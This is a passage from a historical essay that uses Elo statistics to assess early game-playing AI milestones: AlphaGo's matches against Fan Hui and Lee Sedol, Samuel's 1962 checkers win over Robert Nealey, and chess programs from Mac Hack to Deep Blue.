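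A win over a champion wouldn't settle every question about mastery either. Years later, an amateur repeatedly beat one of the strongest Go programs by exploiting a blind spot. In *David beats Go-liath*, Marcus quoted Russell as saying that people had been "far too hasty" to credit machines with superhuman intelligence.

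## What the Fan Hui games showed and what the Lee Sedol match settled

In January 2016, outsiders could compare AlphaGo with human professionals using only ten games, all against one opponent. That is very little evidence, and a score of 5–0 makes it look like more.

### How much ten games can show

Suppose AlphaGo had the same chance *p* of winning each formal game. It would then win all five with probability *p*⁵. By the usual convention, a value of *p* is hard to believe if it would produce a score this good less than 5% of the time. The lowest believable value is therefore

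$$p = 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.55$$

A 55% chance per game corresponds to a lead of only about 34 Elo points. The 5–0 score on its own shows that AlphaGo was very probably stronger than Fan, but perhaps only slightly. It sets no upper limit on AlphaGo's strength, since even a perfect player could not have scored better.

The informal games do suggest an upper limit, because Fan won two of them. AlphaGo won 80% of all ten games, which corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, or a lead of about 240 points. Applying the 5% rule at both ends gives a range from roughly level with Fan to about 570 points above him. The ten games together are slightly weaker evidence than the five formal games alone that AlphaGo was better than Fan. If the two had been equally strong, AlphaGo would have had about a 3% chance of winning 5–0 and about a 5.5% chance of winning at least eight games out of ten.

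It isn't clear that the two sets of games should be counted together, because the informal games were much faster and so tested something different. AlphaGo may have been weaker at that speed, but two losses are too few to show it. If the losses had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been in the informal five about 22% of the time.

According to Silver and colleagues, Fan chose the time limits himself, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match, so DeepMind did not pick the more favorable half of the results afterwards.

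The calculation also treats the games as repetitions of one experiment, which is not quite accurate. Fan told *Nature*, in an article that *Scientific American* reprinted, that he had expected to win, and that he changed his strategy and "fought more" after losing the first game. He won an informal game on the first afternoon and another on the last, so the results don't clearly show that he was either playing worse over time or learning how to beat the program.

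### The gap between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

DeepMind's *Nature* paper gives the October program a rating of 3,140. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues about a later version, gives the same program 3,144. For comparisons with people, the figure is mostly the 8–2 score expressed as a rating, rather than a separate measurement of AlphaGo's strength.

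DeepMind rated its programs by playing them against each other. This gives only the differences between ratings, so Silver and colleagues fixed Fan's rating at 2,908, his figure on Go Ratings when they submitted the paper. They added his ten games against AlphaGo to the tournament results, ignoring the different time limits. Fan had played none of the other programs, so those ten games were the only link between the machines' ratings and human ones. This put AlphaGo 232 points ahead of Fan, which implies that it should win 79% of their games, almost exactly the share it had won. Any error in Fan's rating, which was based on few games, carries over to AlphaGo's.

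Earlier handicap games offer a rough outside check on DeepMind's rating scale. On that scale Crazy Stone had 1,929 points, 979 fewer than Fan. The paper equates 230 points with about one amateur grade on the KGS server, so the gap comes to a little over four grades, or four handicap stones. Crazy Stone had beaten professionals with a four-stone handicap in 2013 and 2014. Those games involved different professionals and an older version of the program, but at least the scale isn't wildly wrong.

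The evidence for Lee Sedol's rating is more informal. A mailing-list post, *computer go player kicks human butt*, placed him among the world's top ten and 600 points above Fan, which would make his rating about 3,500. This fits later figures from Go Ratings. SHINE's *Go champ primed for battle with computer* reported that AlphaGo entered that list in March 2016 in fourth place with 3,533 points, so a rating of about 3,500 would be unsurprising for a top-ten player.

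With Lee at 3,500 and AlphaGo at 3,144, the gap is 356 points and AlphaGo's chance in a single game is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{356/400}} \approx 0.114$$

To win a five-game match it would need three, four or five wins, and the chance of that is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5 \approx 0.012$$

By this estimate, the October program would have had about a 1% chance of beating Lee. But the estimate treats AlphaGo's lead over Fan as known, though it was still very uncertain after ten games. The table repeats the calculation for the lowest lead in the range, DeepMind's figure, and the highest lead.

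| AlphaGo's lead over Fan | Chance per game against Lee | Chance of winning a five-game match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3% | 0.03% |
| 236 points | 11% | 1.2% |
| 570 points | 47% | 44% |

The best single guess was that the October program would lose badly to Lee, as the sceptics thought. But judging by the scores against Fan Hui alone, it could have been nearly as good as Lee.

### What professionals saw in the games

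Strong players could learn more from AlphaGo's moves than from its win count. Lee thought AlphaGo had reached the top of the amateur level but not yet the professional level, and that he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Ke Jie, the Chinese player who led Go Ratings, and Mi Yuting, also from China, thought it played at about the level of a candidate for professional status. Shi Yue, another leading Chinese player, thought it was already at the professional level and warned that Lee would not have an easy time.

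Lee's estimate agrees surprisingly well with the ratings. At 230 points per amateur grade, a gap of 356 points is about a stone and a half. The two estimates are nearly independent, because Lee judged the quality of the play and DeepMind's rating came from the results. Their agreement is probably the best evidence that the sceptics were right about the October program.

These players placed AlphaGo below professional level even though it had just beaten a professional 5–0, presumably because they were comparing it with the young professionals they met in tournaments in Korea and China, and didn't consider Fan to be of that standard. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo*, a preview of the March match by a 3-dan amateur who had studied several professional reviews, concluded that Fan had made a number of mistakes that Lee was unlikely to make. AlphaGo had made mistakes too. Reviewers complained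 in particular that it sometimes lost sight of the board as a whole, and one Chinese professional, Tang Yi, thought Fan had missed a good chance to punish it in the fifth game.

Some of these apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. AlphaGo aimed only to win, whatever the margin, so once ahead it had no reason to play the most ambitious move. In the second formal game it could have captured a group of white stones in the lower left, but it played elsewhere, possibly because that was the safer way to win. A reviewer looking only at the moves can't easily distinguish caution from weakness. Thomas Hsiang, a vice-president of the International Go Federation, replayed all five games and told the American Go Association that AlphaGo was "clearly the stronger player". Hajin Lee, the federation's secretary general and a Korean professional, told the association that she still doubted it could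 play the world's best, but that "maybe it becomes stronger when it faces a stronger opponent". If it did, the games against Fan would have made AlphaGo look weaker than it was.

### Forecasts for March

Anyone predicting the Seoul match also had to guess how much AlphaGo would improve in the five months between the two matches. Lee predicted he would win in a landslide. David Fotland, the Go programmer who had called AlphaGo's leap unprecedented, also expected Lee to win, as did Schaeffer. But Fotland told Scientific American that "the pro will be shocked at how strong the program is". David Silver of DeepMind said he had put no money on AlphaGo but would be "very disappointed" to lose.

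Hajin Lee was the only one of them to give a number. She had first assumed that the challengers had no idea how strong the top players were, but after hearing more about AlphaGo, she told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by Scientific American, that each side had a 50% chance. This forecast was much bolder than it sounds because, for the match to be even, AlphaGo had to be about 350 points stronger than its October rating. She must have thought that the rating was too low, that the program was improving very fast, or both. The doubts she expressed to the American Go Association appeared on the same day, which suggests that she was very unsure.

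Ke Jie came closest to identifying what would matter. He said AlphaGo's power was still limited in October, but found the program's ability to learn and evolve terrifying.

### The match in Seoul

Lee and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of a million dollars. Each side had two hours, twice as long as in London, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee was in good form and had won a major Korean title a few weeks earlier.

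AlphaGo won the first game after 186 moves. *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (Chouard, 2016) describes watching it beside Hassabis and Silver. Towards the end, Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional commentating for the public, still called the game "very close". Hassabis, who had access to the program's own evaluation, shook his head, and Lee resigned soon afterwards. Lee told the press he was in shock, much as Fotland had predicted.

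If a professional of the highest rank could watch AlphaGo win a game and think the game nearly level, the professionals who assessed its play against Fan in January may have underrated it for the same reason. But the players who compared the two matches did see a difference in the play itself. Redmond found AlphaGo more aggressive than it had been in October, and Cho Hanseung, a Korean professional, thought it had improved greatly.

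AlphaGo also won the second and third games. Lee said after the second that he had never felt ahead. He won the fourth with move 78, an unexpected play in the centre. According to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, Hassabis called this the turning point and said that AlphaGo had rated it extremely unlikely that Lee would play there. The program then made several strange moves that lost points, and it resigned after move 180. AlphaGo won the fifth game, the longest at 280 moves, and took the match 4–1.

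AlphaGo's 4–1 win is strong evidence that Lee was not much stronger, but much weaker evidence that AlphaGo was the better player. A program with an 11% chance of winning each game would do that well only about once in 1,300 matches. But a program equal to Lee would win 4–1 or 5–0 about 19% of the time, and by the 5% rule Lee could have been as much as 110 points stronger. The match settled that a program could compete with the very best players over five serious games, the test that Schaeffer and others had asked for, but not whether any human player was still better.

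During the match, Ke Jie said that AlphaGo was "weaker than me", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGO AI to take on the reigning Go world champion* (2016), though SHINE reports that he put his chance of winning at 60%. That chance would give him a lead of about 70 Elo points over AlphaGo, which the games against Lee could not rule out.

The human ranking list did not settle the question either. It included AlphaGo only after Lee had beaten it, probably because a rating method cannot set an upper limit on the strength of a player who has never lost. AlphaGo rose from fourth to second after the last game, and in July it passed Ke Jie to become number one, according to The Jakarta Post's *AlphaGo now world's No 1 Go player* (2016). It had played no public games since March, so the change probably came from other players' new games.

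A later version, AlphaGo Master, provided stronger evidence in January 2017 by winning all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The calculation that gave a lead of 34 points for a 5–0 score gives more than 500 for 60–0. Online games are less formal than a title match, but the lead would still be large after a generous allowance for that.

### How much AlphaGo improved in five months

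In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues rate the version that beat Lee at 3,739, which is 595 points above the version that beat Fan. If Lee's rating was about 3,500, the version he faced should have won 80% of its games against him, and it won four out of five. This agreement doesn't confirm the rating, because DeepMind used the match to calculate it. DeepMind had good reason to do so, since Silver and colleagues warn that ratings based only on games between versions of AlphaGo are unrealistically high.

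The real gain may therefore have been smaller than 595 points, and the October program may have been better than its rating. If it was 570 points above Fan, the top of the range in the table, it would have beaten Lee 4–1 or better about 15% of the time, so the scores against the two men cannot rule out that the program improved very little between the matches.

But the changes DeepMind describes make it unlikely. The October version's value network had learned from games the policy network played against itself without search. For the March version, DeepMind used fast games played by the complete program, which chose better moves, and repeated the procedure several times. The value network could then learn who wins from a position when both sides play well. DeepMind also made both networks larger and trained them for longer. It replaced the 176 graphics processors with 48 TPUs, Google's own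 chips for neural networks, which let the program evaluate positions faster.

These are substantial changes, and a large gain from them is believable even if the exact figure is not. It is harder to say how much each contributed. Faster chips probably explain part of the gain, just as Brundage thought hardware explained part of AlphaGo's earlier lead over other programs.

The sceptics may well have been right about the program that beat Fan and wrong about how long it would stay at that level. Lee's estimate of a one- or two-stone gap was reasonable for October, but his prediction of a landslide also assumed that he would face roughly the same opponent in March. The record of earlier programs made that assumption somewhat understandable. The handicap they needed against a professional fell from nine stones in 2008 to four in 2013, or about one stone a year. At that pace AlphaGo would have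 needed around eighteen months to close the gap, but by DeepMind's ratings it gained more than two and a half stones in five months.

Lee's defeat in March doesn't by itself prove that people were right to call the October win a breakthrough. It didn't make the earlier program any stronger, and a headline that called the program that beat Fan the master of Go was still wrong when it appeared. But the March match does count against anyone who took Fan's low ranking as a sign that the best players were safe for years. A program's current level is a poor guide to its level a few months later if its developers are still finding large improvements, and the ten games in London gave almost no information about whether they were.

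### South Korea's response

After the match, the Korean Go association gave AlphaGo an honorary 9-dan certificate, the first honorary professional rank it had ever awarded. AFP's *Google's AlphaGo gets 'divine' Go ranking* (2016) quotes the citation, which praised AlphaGo's "sincere efforts" and placed its level "close to the territory of divinity".

On 17 March, two days after the last game, the South Korean government announced that it would invest one trillion won, about 860 million US dollars, in AI research over five years. President Park Geun-hye said that the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

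Park's government had taken a result at Go as a warning about AI in general. Lee was a national hero and had lost in Seoul in front of hundreds of journalists, so the government was under political pressure to respond, whatever the match had shown about technology. The five games gave officials no evidence that AlphaGo's methods would be useful to Korean industry, though a research fund might have been a sensible investment anyway.

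## Checkers in 1962: a win over a lesser player taken for mastery

In 1962 a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, won a single game against Robert Nealey, a good but not outstanding player from Connecticut. Many people later came to believe, wrongly, that computers had mastered checkers or even solved it, and that researchers had little left to do there. No program held the world title until Chinook in 1994, and Schaeffer's group did not solve the game until 2007. The 1962 win had nearly the opposite effect of a later win at Go, which led South Korea to spend more on AI research.

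Most of what people now know about the case comes from Schaeffer. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints the account from his book. He had a stake in the story because Chinook had more left to achieve if Samuel's program had achieved little, and he thought the belief that checkers was solved had cost him a research grant. Samuel's papers and other people's analysis of the game provide a partial check on Schaeffer's account. He is right about the main facts but careless about a few details, and he probably blames the Nealey game for too much.

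### How the program learned

Each checkers player starts with twelve pieces on an eight-by-eight board, moves them diagonally forward and captures by jumping. A piece that reaches the far side becomes a king and can also move backwards.

Samuel's program looked ahead through possible moves and replies. It could rarely reach the end of the game, so it needed a way to score the positions where it stopped. It measured features of the board, such as how many squares a player could move to, and added them up:

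$$\text{score} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Each *x* is the measured value of a feature, and each *w* is the weight given to that feature. The program used the same scores to predict its opponent's best replies, and it chose the move with the best outcome against them.

Looking ahead took a lot of computer time. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967), gave the example of a game with eight possible moves at every turn. Looking ten moves ahead, five for each side, means examining about a billion positions, which would have taken his computer over a thousand hours. A technique called alpha-beta pruning skips any line of play that one of the players would have avoided earlier. In the ideal case it leaves about 66,000 positions, which would have taken five minutes, without changing the move the program chooses. The reduction in real games was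 smaller, but still often a thousandfold or more.

Samuel was mainly interested in how a program could improve with experience. One of his methods, rote learning, stored positions from earlier games with the scores the program had calculated for them. When a later search stopped at a stored position, the program could use the saved score and so in effect search further ahead. Rote learning improved play slowly but steadily, and helped most in the opening and the endgame. His other method, generalisation learning, adjusted the weights in the formula for scoring positions. It worked faster and was surprisingly good in the middle of the game, but it soon stopped improving. The program could change how much each feature counted, but it couldn't invent new features, and the ones Samuel and his expert advisers had thought of were not good enough.

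Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a program could learn to play better than its author in eight to ten hours of machine time. It needed only the rules, a sense of direction, and an incomplete list of features with unspecified weights. This was a remarkable demonstration of learning, but Samuel admitted that he was not a very good player, so surpassing him was a modest achievement in checkers.

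According to the Centre for Computing History's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, Samuel also used the annotated expert games in *Lee's Guide to Checkers* to adjust the program's criteria until it chose the experts' moves as often as possible. He had therefore used both of AlphaGo's main sources of skill, expert games and self-play, about half a century earlier. The largest difference is that AlphaGo's networks learned most of their own features.

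### Why Samuel's program played Nealey

In 1961 Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were putting together *Computers and Thought*, the first collection of papers on AI. They asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the best game his program had played, and he decided to get one by challenging a strong player. Schaeffer could not find out why Samuel picked Nealey, a blind man from Stamford, Connecticut. The editors had asked for the program's best game, which is by definition not a typical one, and this limits what the result can show.

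IBM's *Research News* described Nealey as "a former Connecticut checkers champion, and one of the nation's foremost players". In the University of Alberta extract, Schaeffer replies that Nealey did not win the state title until 1966, four years after the game. Even that title would have been weak evidence of mastery, since no recognised master had ever won it. Nealey stayed away from the US championship and the other leading events, and seems to have made his reputation by beating local players. He called himself a master, but *Solving the Game of Checkers* (Schaeffer and Lake, 1996) rates him, at his best, one class below.

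IBM had commercial reasons to like an impressive story. Thomas Watson, the company's president, predicted that an earlier demonstration of the program to shareholders would raise the share price by fifteen points, and it did. This doesn't prove that anyone at IBM knowingly exaggerated Nealey's record, since the writer may have believed what Nealey said about himself.

### Two blunders in one game

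The program played Black and moved first. After its sixteenth move, each side had five pieces left, and the game was a draw with correct play. Nealey's only piece on his back row was helping to stop Black's pieces from becoming kings. He moved it forward from g1 to f2, and the program's reply guaranteed it a king. According to later analysis by Chinook, only h4 to g5 would have held the draw.

Schaeffer treats the mistake as proof that Nealey was not one of the country's best players. He points out that Chinook, in about 1995, needed to search only eleven moves ahead, counting both sides, to see that Black would win. That figure makes the loss sound easier to calculate than it was, because Chinook had a database with the correct result of every position with eight or fewer pieces, and its search only had to reach one of those. On the blog brainwagon, a programmer describes giving the position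 to his own checkers program, milhouse. It searched eighteen moves ahead and still chose Nealey's losing move, probably because he had given it no special bonus for guarding the back row. Schaeffer's harsh judgement seems fair for a different reason. Keeping some pieces on the back row is one of the basic principles of checkers, so a strong player would hardly have needed to calculate.

The program then nearly threw away the win on move 25 by advancing a back-row piece from d8 to c7. The notes published with the game, which Schaeffer attributes to Samuel, call this move a masterstroke that made Black's win certain. According to Chinook, it was a terrible blunder. Nealey could have drawn by moving from g5 to h6 and then making a king on b8. Instead he moved from g5 to f6, which led to an exchange of pieces, and he resigned after the program's 27th move.

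Chinook was Schaeffer's own program, so a second opinion is useful. brainwagon reports that Martin Fierz, who annotated the game online, also called the program's move "awful". With a deeper search, milhouse preferred moving the king back from e3 to d4, which the blogger gives as the correct move.

Nealey noticed none of this. He wrote afterwards that the machine had played a perfect ending and that no person had given him such competition in an endgame since 1954. He also said that all the moves before his mistake had already been published, apart from several deliberate departures from the books. If so, the original part of the game was short and contained a serious error by each side.

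A weak opponent can therefore make a program's mistakes harder to notice. Nealey didn't punish the blunder, so it didn't affect the result, and his praise then helped keep it out of the commentary. Schaeffer writes that he was the first to point it out in print, more than thirty years after the game. The games against Fan Hui raised a milder form of the same problem, since Tang Yi thought Fan had missed a good chance to punish AlphaGo. However, strong professionals looked for AlphaGo's mistakes within weeks, while no comparable group seems to have examined Samuel's game.

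### The program's later results

Nealey and the program played a six-game rematch by post the following year. He studied the positions at home, largely by touch, typed his moves on postcards and sent them to IBM's research centre in New York State. The computer averaged about a minute per move, and Nealey about three. After more than five months he had won one game and drawn five.

Nealey won the six-game rematch 3.5 to 2.5, counting draws as half a point. Schaeffer and Lake call this a decisive victory, but by the Elo formula the score suggests a lead of only about 60 rating points. Including the 1962 game, each side had one win, and the other five games were draws. Seven games can't settle much, but they suggest that Samuel's program was about as good as Nealey. That was a fine achievement for a computer of the early 1960s, but it could support the claim of mastery only if Nealey had been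 as good as IBM said.

The program did much worse against the best players. Schaeffer writes in his book that Samuel took it to the 1966 world championship match between Walter Hellman, the American champion, and Derek Oldbury of England. IBM sponsored the match on condition that both men also play the program. Each played it four times, and it lost all eight games. Top players usually draw most of their games with each other. In a 1992 title match, 33 of 39 games were draws. A program that avoided defeat in one game out of three would have only about a 4% chance of losing eight in a row, so this one was far below championship level.

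The details are less certain. Schaeffer and Lake's earlier paper dates the eight losses to 1965. Samuel also gives 1965 in a footnote to his 1967 paper, but he says Hellman won four games by mail and drew one hurried game over the board, and he doesn't mention Oldbury there. Samuel and Schaeffer may be describing different occasions, or Schaeffer may have confused some facts. The program does slightly better in Samuel's version, but the conclusion is the same. Samuel adds that K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, had recently beaten current versions of the program twice.

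### How people came to think that checkers was solved

After 1962, writers wrongly claimed that computers could beat anyone at checkers and that computers had solved the game. In February 1978, Clark Whelton wrote in *Horizon* magazine that computers "had long since been unbeatable" at basic games such as checkers. A year later, Richard Restak's *The Brain: The Last Frontier* called an improved version of Samuel's program virtually unbeatable and said it had even defeated champions. Lynn Steen had gone further in 1975, claiming in *Science News* that computers could play checkers by looking all the way to the end of the game.

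Schaeffer's list of such errors wrongly begins with the mathematician Richard Bellman, who in 1965 thought it safe to predict that checkers would be "a completely decidable game" within ten years. *Thomas Ströhlein's Endgame Tables* (Haworth, 2020) includes Bellman's whole paper as supplementary material, and Bellman does not claim in it that Samuel or anyone else had solved checkers. He called Samuel's program the most successful so far and proposed a different method, dynamic programming, which works backwards from positions with known results. His prediction was more than thirty years too early, but it makes sense only if checkers was still unsolved. Schaeffer and Lake, who also get Bellman's name wrong, present the prediction as a consequence of the Nealey game.

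It is also unclear how many of the later claims go back to the win over Nealey. Of the three writers from the 1970s, only Restak names Samuel in the passages Schaeffer quotes. By then a team at Duke University had built a stronger program, which beat the grandmaster Elbert Lowder in an informal game in May 1977 but lost its match against him by two games to one, with two draws. News of that program may have encouraged Whelton and Restak, though Whelton's "long since" suggests he had something older in mind.

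Schaeffer himself provides better evidence that the story of Samuel's program reached people who should have known better, and his admission is believable because it embarrasses him. In *One Jump Ahead*, Schaeffer (2009) recalls two colleagues asking him over lunch in 1988 what had become of computer checkers. Schaeffer, an expert on computer chess, told them that someone called Samuel had written a program in the 1960s that beat a strong player and was eventually good enough to compete with the best in the world.

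Samuel never made such claims. He wrote in the summary of his 1967 paper that the program still could not outplay checkers masters. Schaeffer and Lake report that in private letters he apologised for the trouble the misconception had caused and admitted that he had no idea how to make the program good enough to face the world champion. The misconception persisted despite his published statement. The defeats by Hellman and Oldbury did not correct it either, presumably because far fewer people heard about them than about the win. In 2016, by contrast, DeepMind announced the match against Lee Sedol together with the win over Fan, so anyone who read about the win could expect a harder test within weeks.

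### What the mistake cost

Schaeffer and Lake overstate the effect of the one win when they write that it made all the AI research that might have used checkers switch to chess. The Duke team worked on checkers in the 1970s, and chess had attracted AI researchers before 1962. Samuel himself cites a 1958 paper on chess programs by Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon. Checkers also had low prestige. In the same lunchtime conversation in 1988, Schaeffer told his colleagues that nobody cared about it because it was "a kid's game". People who thought so had a reason to prefer chess whatever they believed about Samuel's program. The belief that computers had already won at checkers probably made the neglect worse, but nobody can say by how much.

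The clearest case of harm is from 1992. Schaeffer met a member of Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council at a conference and asked why it had rejected his request the year before to fund AI research with checkers. The man began his answer by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved that game thirty years earlier. The only record of this is Schaeffer's recollection, and one member's remark may not have been the council's actual reason. The council did give Schaeffer some support, which he acknowledges in both editions of his book. But at least one person who helped to distribute research money wrongly believed that Samuel had solved checkers, and he could have learned otherwise from the first paragraph of Samuel's 1967 paper.

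### Samuel's methods and Nealey's reputation

Nealey's rank doesn't make Samuel's research less valuable. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* credits him with the term "machine learning" and with principles that prepared the way for later programs such as TD-Gammon, which learned backgammon by playing about 300,000 games against itself. IBM is praising its own employee, but the University of Alberta, the home of Chinook, also notes that scientists still frequently cited his work more than thirty years later. His learning methods would have been just as useful if the program had lost in 1962. Similarly, Selman's high opinion of AlphaGo's design didn't depend on how good Fan was.

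IBM now describes Nealey more carefully than it did in 1962, as a self-described checkers master, but it is generous in calling the program's later record against people "mixed". *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) calls him "a capable player" but dates the game to 1963. Other accounts still overstate his standing. *Artificial Intelligence*, an introduction for general readers, says the program "easily" defeated the Connecticut state champion. The Centre for Computing History describes Nealey as both state champion and the fourth-ranked player in the United States. He did win the state title, but four years after the game, and nothing in the tournament record that Schaeffer describes could justify a national ranking of fourth.

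## Chess, and how long each game took from strong players to the champion

Chess programs improved slowly and in public. Between 1967 and 1997 they beat club players, then a few stronger ones, then grandmasters, and finally the world champion. At each stage people tried to predict when programs would reach the next, and their guesses were sometimes too early and sometimes too late.

Chess players have used Elo ratings for decades, so the gaps between these stages are easier to measure than in checkers or Go. An average tournament player has a rating of about 1,500, a master about 2,200 and a grandmaster roughly 2,500 or more. International master is the title just below grandmaster.

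### Club players and David Levy's bet

Mac Hack, by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, was the first program to play people in a formal tournament. It lost four games and drew one at a weekend event in Boston in January 1967. According to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, Greenblatt's colleagues saw the program as a step towards a true thinking machine, while a newspaper ran the headline "MIT Computer Loses to Human in Chess". A report in the chess press, reproduced in Chess for All Ages (2017), called the machine a beginner with extremely erratic play and gave it a provisional rating of 1,239.

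That description was soon out of date. Mac Hack beat a player rated 1,500 the same year, and in his history of early computer chess for ChessBase, Schaeffer calls the program a breakthrough. Greenblatt recalled that its official rating was about 1,523 and that it beat a player rated 1,720. Mac Hack also beat Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had doubted that a computer could beat even a child. Greenblatt said Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, so the win didn't show much about the program, though it did refute Dreyfus's prediction.

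Others had expected machines to win sooner than they did. Marsland and Schaeffer (1990) recall in *ComputerChess History* that in 1958 AI optimists predicted machines would beat everyone at chess within ten years. Ten years later, David Levy, a British international master, bet the AI pioneer John McCarthy that no program would beat him in a match in the next ten.

Levy saw no point in playing a formal match until 1977, when a Northwestern University program called Chess 4.5 began to do well, according to the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet*. One cause of the improvement was iterative deepening. A program that uses it searches one move ahead, then two, then three, and uses each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Alpha-beta pruning skips more lines when the program examines the best moves first, so the shallow searches save more time than they take. Monty Newborn,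 who helped organise the first tournament for chess programs, said this technique raised programs from strong amateur to almost master level in a year or two.

According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Levy won his bet in 1978 by beating Chess 4.7 in Toronto, although he lost the fourth game. If single games count, a program beat an international master eleven years before Deep Thought beat Levy 4–0 in December 1989. Levy had written in 1973 that he would still win if the bet ran for ten more years. He was right, because his loss to Deep Thought came about a year after the extended bet would have ended.

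In 1984, panelists at a computing conference still could not agree on whether a machine would ever beat the best human chess player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*.

### The first grandmasters to lose

At a press conference in January 1988, Garry Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer could beat a grandmaster before 2000. A computer did so within the year, though people disagreed about which win came first.

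In August, Deep Thought, a machine built by graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University, beat Igor Ivanov. Ivanov was only an international master, but Berliner (1989) writes in *Deep Thought Wins Fredkin Intermediate Prize* that people generally considered him as strong as an average grandmaster. In September, Hitech, a rival machine from the same university, beat the grandmaster Arnold Denker by 3.5 to 0.5. In *Hitech Defeats Denker in AGS Challenge Match*, Berliner, who worked on Hitech, calls this the first defeat of a grandmaster by a machine. But he acknowledges that Denker, a former US champion rated only 2,410, no longer played as actively as he had at his peak.

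Then in November Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen of Denmark, a former contender for the world title, and tied for first place in a tournament in California. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of its builders, announced in AIList Digest (1988) that Larsen was the first grandmaster to lose to a computer in a regular tournament. Writers on computer chess often choose this game as the milestone, and Larsen was a better player than Denker. The Harvard Crimson's *Chess Champ Mates Computer* (1989) ranks him 96th in the world. His rating of 2,560 was 200 points below Kasparov's, whereas Fan Hui was about 600 points below the best Go players.

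Even so, it was only one game. By Hsu's count, Deep Thought had played three grandmasters by then and lost to the other two, once because of a bug.

The reactions were much like those of January 2016. Raymond Keene, a grandmaster who had never really believed that computers would beat grandmasters, wrote that "that breakthrough has now occurred" (Keene (1988), in *Henceforward*, a chess column). Nigel Short, then the third-strongest player in the world, wondered aloud about a second career when the journalist Lawson told him the news (Lawson (1989), in *The Pentagon Plays Chess*). Lawson also reports that Hans Berliner expected a machine stronger than Kasparov in about three years. Levy offered to bet £100,000 that this would not happen, and he would have won.

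Lawson then played Deep Thought himself by telephone, with half an hour for each side. He chose an unusual third move to take the machine out of its stored openings, kept the position quiet, and had a winning game by move 32. He then ran short of time, blundered, and lost. He was an amateur who had not played a tournament game in ten years, and one fast game is limited evidence. Still, he had found a real weakness in Deep Thought, which evaluated quiet positions badly even though it calculated superbly.

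### What "regularly beating grandmasters" meant

Schaeffer's comparison with AlphaGo in 2016 depended on his claim to Scientific American that the chess machine started regularly beating grandmasters in 1989. But *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) reports that by the summer of 1990 Deep Thought had scored only 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters, though it had scored 86% in fourteen against international masters. Its American rating of 2,552 put it in the bottom half of the grandmaster range.

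Deep Thought could do worse at faster speeds, which usually suit machines. In October 1989 four grandmasters played four computers at 25 minutes a side, and Chessprogramming wiki's *Harvard Cup 1989* gives the score as 13.5 to 2.5 for the humans. Deep Thought won one of its four games. In the same month Kasparov beat an experimental version of it twice in New York. Schaeffer's date is reasonable if "regularly" means about half the time against ordinary grandmasters, but a machine at that level was still far below the champion.

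### The last eight years

IBM hired three of Deep Thought's builders in 1989 to make a machine that could beat Kasparov. They argued that they could do it quickly. Programmers had found in the 1970s that searching one ply deeper (one more move by one side) added about 200 rating points. With alpha-beta pruning, each extra ply took about six times as much computing. A machine a thousand times faster could therefore search almost four plies deeper (6⁴ = 1,296) and should gain nearly 800 points.

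Hsu and colleagues put Deep Thought's rating at about 2,600 and Kasparov's record rating at about 2,900 on the American scale. They expected the new machine to reach 3,400 and thought it might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might beat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!" He argued that the best players could prepare to exploit its weaknesses.

IBM renamed the machine Deep Blue, and in 1996 it played its first full match against Kasparov. It examined 100 million positions a second, against 750,000 for Deep Thought. By the rule for plies, that increase of about 133 times was worth about 550 points and should have put Deep Blue some 250 points above Kasparov, with an expected score of 81%. Deep Blue won the first game, which was the first time a reigning champion had lost to a computer in a tournament setting, but Kasparov won the match 4–2,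 according to the Computer History Museum's *Challenging the World Champion*.

For the rematch in May 1997, IBM doubled Deep Blue's speed to 200 million positions a second. The same calculation gives an expected score of 86%. Deep Blue won 3.5 to 2.5, a score of 58%.

The improvement was therefore much smaller than the rule predicted. The rule came from weaker programs, and perhaps each extra ply was worth less at greater depths. But Hsu came to accept a good part of Kasparov's explanation. The Go programmer David Fotland attended a talk that Hsu gave the year after the match. According to his summary, *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland 1998), Hsu put Deep Thought's search at 10 plies and thought that beating Kasparov took 13, but said that speed alone was not enough because a grandmaster would learn the program's weaknesses during a match.

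The team needed special hardware both for the speed and for the remedy. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that 480 custom chips supplied most of the computing power. In an ordinary program, each extra feature it checks in a position slows its search. Hsu built the evaluation into the circuits so that the machine could check many features without slowing down much. In his slides for the talk, hosted by Hot Chips, he describes the aim of including every evaluation term from chess books, plus new terms for every known weakness of computers.

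Someone also had to decide how much each feature was worth. Deep Thought's builders had done this partly by machine, adjusting about 120 numbers until the program's choices best matched those of strong players in 900 sample games, much as Samuel had done with checkers. They admitted that the result was no better than tuning by hand. For the rematch, IBM heavily revised the chip and made the evaluation adjustable between games. Murray Campbell and his fellow builders Hoane and Hsu (2001) list a complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games among the causes of the win, along with parallel hardware and selective deepening of the search.

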